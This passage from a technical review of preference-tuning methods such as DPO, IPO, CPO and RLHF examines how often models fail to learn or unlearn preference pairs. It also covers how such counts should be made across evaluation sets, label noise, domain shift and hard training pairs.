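Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO designed to raise every gap by the same fixed amount. If that amount is 5, the worked pair's ideal gap is −5, so the IPO loss on the pair can reach zero while the rejected answer is still about 150 times as probable as the chosen one.

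### What happened during training

To see whether rankings change in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each with different random seeds. They sampled 1,000 pairs from the training set and tracked whether the model ranked each pair correctly at the start and whether that changed. Because the models had trained on these pairs, an incorrect ranking can't be a failure to generalize.

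In the most fully described Pythia run, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs when validation loss was lowest. Developers normally keep the version from that point because the model starts to overfit afterwards. Training loss had been falling steadily, mostly because the model had widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly, though the ranking of a few pairs reversed. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting had begun.

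Whether the final model ranked a pair correctly depended mainly on whether the reference model had. The pairs it corrected were usually ones the reference model had gotten only slightly wrong. The hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones, in which the chosen answer was usually clearly better.

All nine runs used the same dataset, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. They expect the result to hold on other datasets because nothing in the threshold depends on the dataset. That argument applies to how hard a pair is to correct, but not to how many pairs need correcting, which depends on how the reference model's gaps are distributed in each dataset.

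### Weakening the reference term

If the reference model's errors are what make rankings hard to correct, giving them less influence on the loss should help. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference term by a factor $\gamma$, so that the loss on a pair became

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(g + \gamma c)\big).$$

This is ordinary DPO when $\gamma = 1$, while setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss. With $\gamma = 0$, the worked pair starts with a loss of 1.31 and a weight of 0.73, and reducing the loss to 0.69 is enough to correct the pair's ranking.

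They trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. For each, they compared ranking accuracy with a win rate based on GPT-4's judgments of 500 of the model's answers to training prompts. When $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, the two measures rose and fell together. Smaller values weakened the reference term and let the models move further from the reference, and ranking accuracy then rose as the win rate fell. The same thing happened in the ordinary DPO run described earlier. In that run, test loss was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense.

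Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the two answers' probabilities too far apart damages the general writing ability a model learned in pretraining. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) uses a small example to show that the DPO loss does not prevent such damage. Suppose people like answer A a little more than answer B, and both far more than answer C. The reference model writes only A and B, so every training pair compares those two. A tuned model can correctly rank A above B, and lower its loss by widening the gap between them, but still write C most of the time.

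For reasons like these, Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They use it to study what training does, because many preference methods aim to improve this ranking.

But a weaker reference term doesn't always damage a model's writing. Meng and colleagues' SimPO loss has no reference term, though it adds a fixed target margin. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark comparison, SimPO did about as well as DPO or slightly better on two of three scores. The harm in the Pythia runs may therefore come from how far those models moved, and other parts of a method can limit that movement.

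### Do DPO and RLHF have the same optimum?

The derivation above gives DPO and RLHF the same ideal gap on every pair. Yang and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that the two methods agree only under a condition. Let $\Delta r$ be the true difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. The condition is

$$g_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

for every pair in the data, which means that the RLHF optimum must itself rank every pair correctly. The worked pair meets the condition if 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer and violates it if 70% do.

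They argue that, in the violated case, moving a little probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one at the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss, so the RLHF optimum can't also be DPO's. On the 70% pair, RLHF would stop at a gap of −1.5, whereas DPO would keep increasing the gap.

That step requires all the labels on a pair to favour the same answer. Chen and colleagues assume that the loss also includes labels that disagree with the majority. If 30% of the labels favour the other answer, they limit how far the gap widens, and DPO stops at −1.5, as RLHF does. The step also proves more than Yang and colleagues intend, because when all the labels agree, a wider gap always lowers the DPO loss, including on pairs that meet their condition. The disagreement between the two methods therefore seems to come from treating labels as certain, however the reference model ranks the answers.

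The point still matters in practice because most datasets have one label per pair. On such a pair, taken alone, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum. A reward model trained on single labels can also be overconfident, but in RLHF each of its scores sets a definite stopping point.

The choice of answers to compare can also make DPO's result very different from RLHF's. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) drops the assumption that the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's optimum then moves probability towards answers that appear more often among the chosen than among the rejected, so it depends on how developers sampled the pairs.

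### Attempts to correct more rankings

Yang and colleagues propose a change to the loss called constrained preference optimization (CPO). They subtract a margin $m$ from the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(g - g_{\mathrm{ref}}) - m\big).$$

The preferred answer then needs a larger lead over the rejected one before the loss becomes small. On the worked pair, a margin of 1 would keep the weight at 0.5 when the two answers become equally probable, compared with 0.27 under DPO. The margin for each pair is a constant times the sum of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the two answers, so it is larger when the reference model gives them low probability.

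Taken literally, that formula gives enormous margins. The chosen answer in the worked pair has a reference probability of about $10^{-26}$, so its margin would be about $3 \times 10^{25}$ with the constant of 0.25 used in the experiments. Yang and colleagues presumably used probabilities on some other scale in their experiments, such as per-token averages. If so, the proofs, which use whole-answer probabilities, may not apply to the method they tested.

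CPO's gains on an ordinary reference model were small. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of user queries, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. CPO's 90% confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's but not quite with DPO's.

DPO and CPO differed much more with the deliberately damaged reference models described earlier. Yang and colleagues damaged the models using the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. This fits the idea that DPO struggles to undo a reference model's errors. The setup is close to a worst case, since developers normally start from a model trained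 on good answers.

A further test leaves it unclear whether better rankings produced the better writing. In this test, DPO treated every negative reference gap as zero, so a model no longer got credit for being merely less wrong than its reference. The length-controlled win rate with this change was 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same newer judge. CPO's advantage may come partly from the extra margin it adds on all pairs, including those the reference model already ranked correctly.

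*FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Given the finding that DPO can't correct wrongly ranked pairs, it concludes that training should put less weight on them and more on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Which approach is better depends on why the model ranks the pairs wrongly. If the hard pairs are mostly long answers with ambiguous labels, as the examples from HH-RLHF suggest, training the model to rank them correctly may help little. If the reference model has learned bad habits, as in the damaged models, those pairs contain much of what the tuning needs to teach.

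### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 survey on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest newer figure comes from Yang and colleagues, who report that 45.5% of pairs were violated. This implies that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the rejected answer at least as high a probability as the chosen one in at least that share of its pairs. The model dates from 2024 and had already learned to follow instructions, but the figure was measured before the further round of preference training.

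Newer training methods could change the count in either direction. Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models and methods that collect fresh comparisons on the model's own answers as it trains. A stronger reference model should start with fewer large errors to undo. As with the online models described earlier, fresh comparisons make a count on any fixed set of pairs harder to interpret. A useful repeat would score the same training pairs before and after tuning, and would collect many more than four votes on each. The votes would be the main expense, since scoring takes little compute when the model only has to read the answers.

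## How are unlearned preferences counted across evaluation sets?

Researchers count unlearned preferences by applying one test to every pair in a set, before and after training, and then combining the results from several sets. Seemingly minor choices can change the total by 10 points or more. A careful count has five steps.

1. *Fix the test.* Researchers choose the test, and a rule for ties, before they see any results. With implicit rewards the rule matters a lot, because an untrained model ties on every pair. Without half credit for ties, it gets 0% if the chosen answer needs a strictly higher reward and 100% if a tie is enough.

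2. *Score every pair before and after training.* They keep the result for each pair, since two averages can't show which pairs changed. They also record whether the model trained on those pairs. A failure on a new pair may only mean that the preference didn't generalize.

3. *Fill in the four-outcome table for each set.* The unlearned share is the pairs that stayed wrong plus the pairs that reversed.

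4. *Compare with chance.* The score that guessing would earn depends on how many answers the model has to rank. Two equally good models will also disagree on some pairs, so a few reversals are normal.

5. *Combine the sets.* They state the weight of each set, and report each set separately as well.

### The count in SEAL

SEAL, the comparison of two reward models described earlier, follows most of these steps. Revel and colleagues counted a pair as right if the reward model gave the chosen answer a strictly higher score. The earlier model matched 57% of the human labels on Anthropic's pairs by that test, and the later model, which had trained on those pairs, matched 74%.

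| Outcome | Share of pairs | Number of pairs | Share if the two models erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 48% | 77,000 | 42% |
| Corrected | 26% | 42,000 | 32% |
| Stayed wrong | 18% | 29,000 | 11% |
| Reversed | 8% | 13,000 | 15% |

Alignment resistance, the last two rows together, equals the share of corrected pairs only by coincidence.

The last column multiplies the two models' separate accuracies. For example, if errors were independent, 57% × 26% = 15% of pairs would reverse. The actual figure is about half that, and many more pairs stayed wrong than would if errors were independent. The two models tend to fail on the same pairs, which suggests that those pairs are hard or mislabeled.

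*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) offers another baseline, designed for multiple-choice tests. It assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. With $k$ options, a guesser is wrong $k-1$ times for every lucky hit, so the share of reversals due to luck is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. With two options and SEAL's accuracies, this gives 43% × 26% = 11%. Since the observed 8% is lower, the correction would wipe out the reversals entirely.

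That seems too generous. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, and the table shows that these two models share many of their errors, so independent guessing is a poor description of them. A better baseline would be to retrain the earlier model with a different random seed and count how many pairs change. This would be especially useful here because the later model may come from a separate training run, in which case some of the 8% is ordinary variation between runs.

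Revel and colleagues' count also uses the later model's own training pairs, so the 26% measures how often the model fails to fit its training data. The rate on new pairs would probably be higher.

### Which pairs does the 26% cover?

In their abstract, Revel and colleagues place the 26% "in portions of the dataset where LM-labelers disagreed with human preferences", but in the body of the paper they define it as a share of all pairs. The table supports the definition in the body, because the four outcomes add up to 100% and the two kinds of failure add up to 26%.

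The labeler, GPT-4 Turbo, marked every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs it gave the two answers equivalent marks, so its labels showed no preference. Its rates of agreement with the human labels, given earlier, can therefore cover only the other 27%, or about 43,000 pairs.

If GPT-4 Turbo was undecided equally often in all four outcomes, the published rates suggest that it contradicted the human label in about 30% of those decided pairs. By the same estimate, the reward model also went against the label in about 54% of these disputed pairs, compared with about 14% of the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label. The rate of alignment resistance among disputed pairs is therefore roughly twice the 26% given in the abstract.

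If GPT-4 Turbo's choices replaced the human labels on the decided pairs, the reward model would still disagree with about 23% of them. GPT-4 Turbo's frequent agreement with the reward model against the human label therefore doesn't show that bad labels cause most of the failures. The reward model would now match the label on pairs where it and GPT-4 Turbo had both disagreed with the human label, but it would stop matching on almost as many pairs where only GPT-4 Turbo had disagreed. The yes-or-no marks also don't record how helpful an answer is, so two answers can both be marked helpful when one is much more helpful than the other.

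### What the reward model rewards

To find out which traits the reward model had learned, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were ones the model might pick up by accident. They then fitted a regression,

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

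where $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each pair's shared prompt, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how much the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

This is the source of the rise in harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09 described earlier. Over the same training, the eloquence coefficient fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Together, these changes suggest that the later model depends more on the intended traits and less on eloquence.

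A further regression predicts which pairs the model gets wrong. The model fails more often when the rejected answer has good features, such as eloquence or harmlessness, or when the chosen answer has bad ones, such as sexually explicit content. A model that has learned a general preference for good features over bad ones would fail on pairs whose labels go against that preference. Some of those labels will be mistakes, and others will reflect a reason that the 19 features don't capture.

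Some of the reward model's correct judgments also depend on surface style. Revel and colleagues used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When rewording made a chosen answer less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would stop matching the label rose by 13%.

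They also report alignment resistance of 49% and 66% on two of the earlier model's training sets, which cover web-based question answering and summaries. A rate of 66% means the model did worse than chance on data it had trained on. A calculation error seems at least as likely as a real failure of that size, so the figure needs checking before anyone adds it to a combined count.

### Sampling error

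Few sets are as large as Anthropic's. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly sampled pairs right, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 pairs, this is about 3 points either way. Subsets of common reward-model benchmarks often contain fewer pairs (see the sizes listed in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026)).

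| Set | Size | Margin at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 129 | ±7.5 points |
| JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers | 270 | ±5.2 |
| RewardBench, chat | 350 | ±4.5 |
| RewardBench, safety | 1,431 | ±2.2 |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 | ±0.7 |
| Anthropic's pairs in SEAL | 160,800 | ±0.2 |

On RM-Bench's chat questions, a model's score would have to rise by well over 7 points before we could be confident that the model had improved. These margins also assume that the pairs are independent, so the real margin is wider if several pairs share a prompt.

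Scoring the same pairs before and after training narrows the margin of error on the change. With SEAL's shares and only 1,000 pairs, the margin on the gain in accuracy would be about ±3.4 points, compared with ±4.1 if the two scores came from different samples. Each cell of the table also has a margin of error, so a measured reversal rate of 8% on 1,000 pairs could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 6% to 10%.

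### Pooling or averaging

Suppose a model fails on 20% of the pairs in a set of 10,000 and on 50% of the pairs in a set of 500. Pooling all the pairs gives 2,250 failures out of 10,500, or 21%, which estimates how often the model fails on a pair drawn from the combined data. Averaging the two rates gives 35%, which gives the two kinds of preference equal weight. Both figures are valid, but either is hard to interpret if a report doesn't say how it was calculated.

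The choice can also change which model scores higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains, with 102 to 495 prompts each. Its headline score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The second column below weights each domain by its number of prompts instead.

| Model | Average of domains | Weighted by prompts |
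|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 84.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1 point ahead of the smaller Qwen-based model on the published average, but 4 points behind when domains are weighted by their number of prompts. The order reverses mainly because Gemini does worse in the largest domain, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, and better in two small ones, mathematics and following precise instructions.

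### Two answers or four

A score also depends on how many answers the model compares. Guessing picks the right answer 50% of the time when there are two answers and 25% of the time when there are four. Ranking four answers in exactly the right order, as in the UltraFeedback results from the 2024 survey, happens by chance only about 4% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model extends to picking the best of four answers. If a model ranks the chosen answer above any one rejected answer with odds of $x$ to 1, it ranks the chosen answer above all three with probability $x/(x+3)$. A model that gets 90% of pairs right has odds of 9 to 1, so it would pick the best of four 75% of the time. One that gets 80% of pairs right would do so 57% of the time.

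Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. By this calculation, a model at 90% on pairs would lose 15 points from the change of format even if the new questions were no harder. The formula assumes that the three rejected answers are equally likely to be picked. If a model's mistakes are concentrated in a few prompts where it prefers all three rejected answers to the correct one, the format would account for less of the drop. Either way, the sum of a failure rate from a two-answer set and one from a four-answer set has no clear meaning.

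### Correcting for wrong labels

Some disagreements between a model and a label are the label's fault. Let $e$ be the share of pairs on which the model is truly wrong and $\nu$ the share of labels that are wrong. The model disagrees with the label when exactly one of the two is wrong. If wrong labels fall at random, the observed disagreement $d$ is

$$d = e(1-\nu) + (1-e)\nu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{d-\nu}{1-2\nu}.$$

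With 15% of labels wrong, even a perfect model would match only 85% of them. SEAL's 26% disagreement therefore implies a true error of (0.26 − 0.15)/0.70, or about 16%. Dividing by 0.70 also multiplies the sampling error by about 1.4.

The formula underestimates the model's error when the pairs that are hard for the model are also the ones with bad labels. Suppose half the pairs are easy and all their labels are right, while 30% of the labels on the hard half are wrong, so that 15% of all labels are still wrong. The model is wrong on 2% of the easy pairs and guesses at random on the hard ones. Random guesses disagree with half the labels, however many of those labels are wrong, so the observed disagreement is again 26%. The model's true error is also 26%, but the formula gives 16%.

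Without the assumption of randomness, the same two figures allow a true error anywhere from 11%, if the model rejected every wrong label, to 41%, if it reproduced them all. The latter is a real risk when the count uses pairs the model trained on.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that label errors in preference data usually aren't random, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. The paper's estimates of the share of noisy labels range from 3.6% in HelpSteer to 47.8% in Stanford Human Preferences. If 47.8% of labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would match only 52% of them, and correcting its measured accuracy for the noise would multiply any sampling error by about 22. The Stanford labels come from Reddit votes, so the high estimate may partly reflect the difference between popularity and quality.

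A better way to correct the count is to collect fresh labels on two random samples, one from the pairs where the model disagrees with the original label and one from the pairs where it agrees. Suppose the model disagrees with 26% of the labels, and 40% of the original labels are wrong in the first sample and 6% in the second. The model's true error rate is then 0.26 × 0.60 + 0.74 × 0.06, or 20%. About 15% of all the labels are wrong, as before, but the correction no longer requires an assumption about how the wrong labels are split between the two groups.

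### How often people disagree

An error rate of 15% is realistic for human labels. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), three people compared answers to questions about engineering and cooking, with 60 comparisons in each subject. They agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. If each person errs independently at a rate $\nu$, two people agree with probability $(1-\nu)^2 + \nu^2$. Agreement of 69% to 77% then implies an error rate of 13% to 19%, although 60 comparisons are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

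For the summaries that Rafailov and colleagues tested, two people agreed 65% of the time when both summaries came from good systems. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 23%, so no model could be expected to match more than about 77% of such labels on new pairs. This ceiling falls as the two answers become closer in quality, so it is lowest on the pairs where a model is most likely to fail.

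These counts assume that one answer in each pair is truly better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which better procedures can reduce, from disagreement caused by people's different beliefs and experiences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preferences that remained ill-defined even under a structured labeling protocol. When neither answer is truly better, a count should report how the votes split instead of an error rate.

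### Moving to a new domain

A preference can count as learned on one evaluation set and unlearned on another that appears to test the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. Their largest shift was from preferences about summaries of informal Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. GPT-5-nano judged each model's summary against a reference summary. The resulting win rates measure how well a model writes summaries, not how it ranks fixed pairs.

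The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. DPO, PPO and GRPO all started from the same supervised fine-tuned model and used only Reddit preferences. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Reddit | News | Difference | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
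| Untuned | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | | |
| then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | +30.3 | +22.0 |
| then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | +3.0 | +22.7 |
| then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | −15.3 | +23.6 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the differences that DPO and similar offline methods specialize too much in the training domain, while GRPO avoids this. The last two columns, which subtract the fine-tuned model's win rates, support a milder conclusion. All three methods improved the news summaries by nearly the same amount, and DPO's difference is large mainly because it improved the Reddit summaries far more. Even the untuned model was 29 points worse on news, so most of DPO's 31.8-point difference could be due to the new domain's difficulty.

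A small difference between domains can also mean that training taught the model almost nothing. After DPO, OLMo-3-7B had win rates only 1 point apart, 40.7% on Reddit and 41.7% on news, but the supervised model had scored 43.1% and 39.0% before DPO. Comparing domains is therefore only informative alongside the scores from before training.

The judge can also miss a failure. Win rates hardly changed when Karouzos and colleagues tested models on cooking questions instead of engineering ones, even though models trained on engineering answers often treated cooking as a problem in heat and fat. When they used a judge instructed to penalize answers in the wrong style for the subject, the engineering-trained DPO model's win rate on cooking fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

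When a larger model wrote the preferred summaries of news articles used for training, the news win rate rose further, reaching 78.5% with DPO. However, the summaries became much more alike. About 10% followed a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of summaries from models trained on Reddit. Each summary was fluent on its own, and the judge saw only one at a time, so it could not detect the repetition.

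The results for safety preferences were less clear. A model trained with GRPO on cybercrime prompts gave safe answers to 43.9% of new cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of prompts about violence, compared with 38.4% and 32.9% for the untuned model. The model had barely learned to refuse in the original domain, so the low score on violence may not reflect a failure to carry refusals over to a new kind of harm.

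### After a second round of training

Developers often train on one preference after another, so a count of unlearned preferences made after the first round may be out of date after the second. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference and then another, trying both orders on each of four datasets. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small weight matrices added to the model, and kept the original weights frozen.

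After each round, they measured reward accuracy for both preferences on 422 to 1,000 held-out pairs, counting ties as half correct. They used the original model as the reference every time. DPO's own reference model changed between rounds, so implicit rewards based on it would not have been on the same scale.

| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | First preference after round one | First preference after round two |
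|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness | harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness | helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity | coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence | verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness | harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness | helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following | honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
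| UltraFeedback | honesty | instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

In five of the eight cases, the first preference lost between 6 and 11 points. It never fell below the 50% that the original model scores by definition. Both UltraFeedback preferences improved, but by less than the sampling error on about 700 pairs. The two preferences overlap heavily, since training on instruction following alone had already raised the honesty score to 84.3%. All the runs used one random seed, so the smaller changes in the table may not repeat.

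In HH-RLHF, the first round of training, on harmlessness, moved most helpfulness pairs the wrong way, leaving helpfulness at 38.1% before it had any training of its own. The second round, on helpfulness, raised it by 19.7 points to 57.8%, more than the 16.1 points it gained when trained first. Helpfulness still ended lower than it did when trained first, but only because it began the second round at 38.1%.

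Average margins can hide this kind of loss. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the average implicit reward margin on helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23 during harmlessness training, while accuracy dropped by 10 points. A minority of pairs must have gained a lot while others fell below zero.

Accuracy doesn't give the number of reversals. When helpfulness accuracy on HH-RLHF fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, at least 10.7% of pairs went from right to wrong. The true share could be as high as 44.6% if the second round also corrected many other pairs. Bhandari and colleagues don't publish the four-outcome table needed to calculate it, but they do report changes in the gap per token for individual pairs. On UltraFeedback, this gap fell for about a fifth of the pairs even though accuracy rose.

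They also sorted the pairs by how strongly the model favoured the chosen answer after the first round. In the HH-RLHF run that lost the most helpfulness, the preference weakened most in the strongest quarter of pairs and hardly changed in the weakest quarter. Some of that could be regression to the mean, since pairs with unusually high scores tend to drop when tested again. But on UltraFeedback the preference strengthened most in the strongest quarter, which regression to the mean can't explain.

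One possible cause is that the second preference changes the weights in the opposite direction to the first. Bhandari and colleagues compared the directions in which the two preferences would change the weights and found them almost perpendicular in all eight runs. They take this as evidence against direct conflict and suggest gradual drift instead. This evidence is fairly weak, because the adapters have about 84 million trainable parameters, and unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. A slight opposition repeated over hundreds of steps might still matter.

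### Counts from reward-model benchmarks

Many of the recent figures on how often reward models prefer the wrong answer come from benchmarks. These usually test a model only once, after training, and often on preferences that may not have been in its training data. An error therefore shows that the model lacks a preference, but not that the model was trained on that preference.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the chosen answer meets one user's stated needs and the rejected answer avoids them. The headline score for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, is 75.94%, but this comes from its best of three domains. Weighting the domains by size gives 74.8%.

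In the main test, the models saw nothing about the user, because Ma and colleagues left out the user's history, which standard reward models can't process well. A model can't be expected to predict a person's tastes without any information about them, so the 25% error rate is weak evidence about whether preference training works. The models probably beat chance because the chosen answers were also somewhat better in general. Human raters gave the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones about 4.4.

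The same reward model's accuracy can vary widely between benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, but gets 67% to 72% in the three personal domains. The actual gap is larger because most RewardBench 2 items require picking the best of four answers. By the earlier formula, 84.1% on that task corresponds to roughly 94% on pairs.

Researchers also disagree about how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the behaviour of a language model tuned with it. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites several studies that question the link. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores correlated well with results when a reward model picked the best of several finished answers. The scores were less reliable for RLHF, where results could get much worse if the reward model and the language model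 came from different model families.

A count made on a reward model is therefore a poor substitute for one made on the tuned language model. *RMGAP* (2026) gets closer by including two DPO-tuned language models, Zephyr-7B-Beta and Tülu 3 8B, alongside ordinary reward models in its 24 tested configurations. It scores these two models by their implicit rewards.

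## Which preferences are learned late or not at all?

Models trained on different samples of the same preference data tend to learn the same pairs early and the same pairs late. Gao and colleagues ran DPO 40 times, with ten different training samples for each of four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the models learned 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs in much the same order every time.

Some pairs are consistently hard to learn. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether developers should drop these pairs, give them more weight or train on them differently.

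### Measuring the difficulty of a pair

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by a pair's *learned step*, the training step after which the chosen answer keeps a lead of more than 0.4 in implicit reward. If $m_t$ is the lead at step $t$, the learned step is

$$\mathrm{LS} = \min\{\,s : m_t > 0.4 \text{ for every step } t > s\,\}.$$

If a pair's lead passes 0.4 at step 200, falls below it at step 350 and rises above it permanently at step 500, the learned step is about 500. In the 40 runs, learned steps ranged from 1 to 948. The formula assigns the final step to a pair whose lead never reaches 0.4, so a very late learned step can mean that the model learned the preference at the end or that it never did.

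Gao and colleagues compute the learned step only on held-out pairs, because on training pairs it would partly reflect when each pair came up in training. A model can learn a held-out preference only from other pairs, so a pair counts as easy if the model can learn its preference from the rest of the data.

Testing every pair after every update takes a lot of compute, so they use *validation loss* as a substitute. They split the dataset at random into two halves, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each model's DPO loss on the half it hasn't seen. They repeat this for three different splits and average each pair's three losses. A lead of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.51, and a loss above 0.69 means that training on other pairs moved the model away from the preference. For each of the four models, a pair's average validation loss correlated with its average learned step at about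 0.92 to 0.93.

Both measures depend on implicit reward, so the rejected answer can still be the more probable one even in an easy pair.

The more obvious features of a pair are poor predictors of its difficulty. Harder pairs tended to have longer answers, and the reward model ArmoRM tended to score their rejected answers further above the chosen ones. But when Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three levels of difficulty, the levels overlapped heavily in length, ArmoRM scores and GPT-4 ratings.

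### The effect of hard pairs on training

To test the effect of hard pairs, Gao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They presented the pairs in random order, from easiest to hardest, or in random order without the hardest 40% to 50%. They then used ArmoRM to compare the models' answers to 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

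Training on the hard pairs in UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Training on the easy pairs gave similar results whether they were sorted or shuffled.

The method they built on this finding, *Selective DPO*, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, starting with the easiest pairs. The table compares it with ordinary DPO, whose scores come from the SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues.

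| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

Part of the gain comes from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness, but most of it remains after correcting for length. The ranking also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training six models on half the data each, equivalent to three full passes, before the final run begins. A smaller model can do the ranking with less compute. When a 3-billion-parameter model ordered the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the results were only slightly worse than when the larger model used its own ordering.

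### Limited capacity or bad labels?

Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. For their main evidence, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, from easiest to hardest, with ten runs per size. They then fitted a curve to the win rate over the course of training. The fitted curve peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

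They also tested three other explanations, each with Mistral-7B on the Argilla pairs.

- *Wrong labels.* Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, as described earlier, didn't help, though a sizable minority of those labels could still be wrong.
- *Distribution shift.* The hard pairs might be a different kind of text, so that the model forgets what it learned from the easy ones when it reaches them. Gao and colleagues mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, so that the model kept seeing both kinds. This didn't help either.
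- *A badly chosen learning rate.* Raising or lowering the size of the updates neither reduced the drop nor delayed it.

These tests are useful but cover only one model and the cleaner of the two datasets. The drop was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labeling errors, so bad labels may matter more there. Gao and colleagues tried correcting UltraFeedback's labels with ArmoRM before ordinary DPO, but Mistral's length-controlled win rate rose only from 15.1% to 15.4%, and Llama's from 18.2% to 19.1%. However, that correction can only fix errors that ArmoRM detects.

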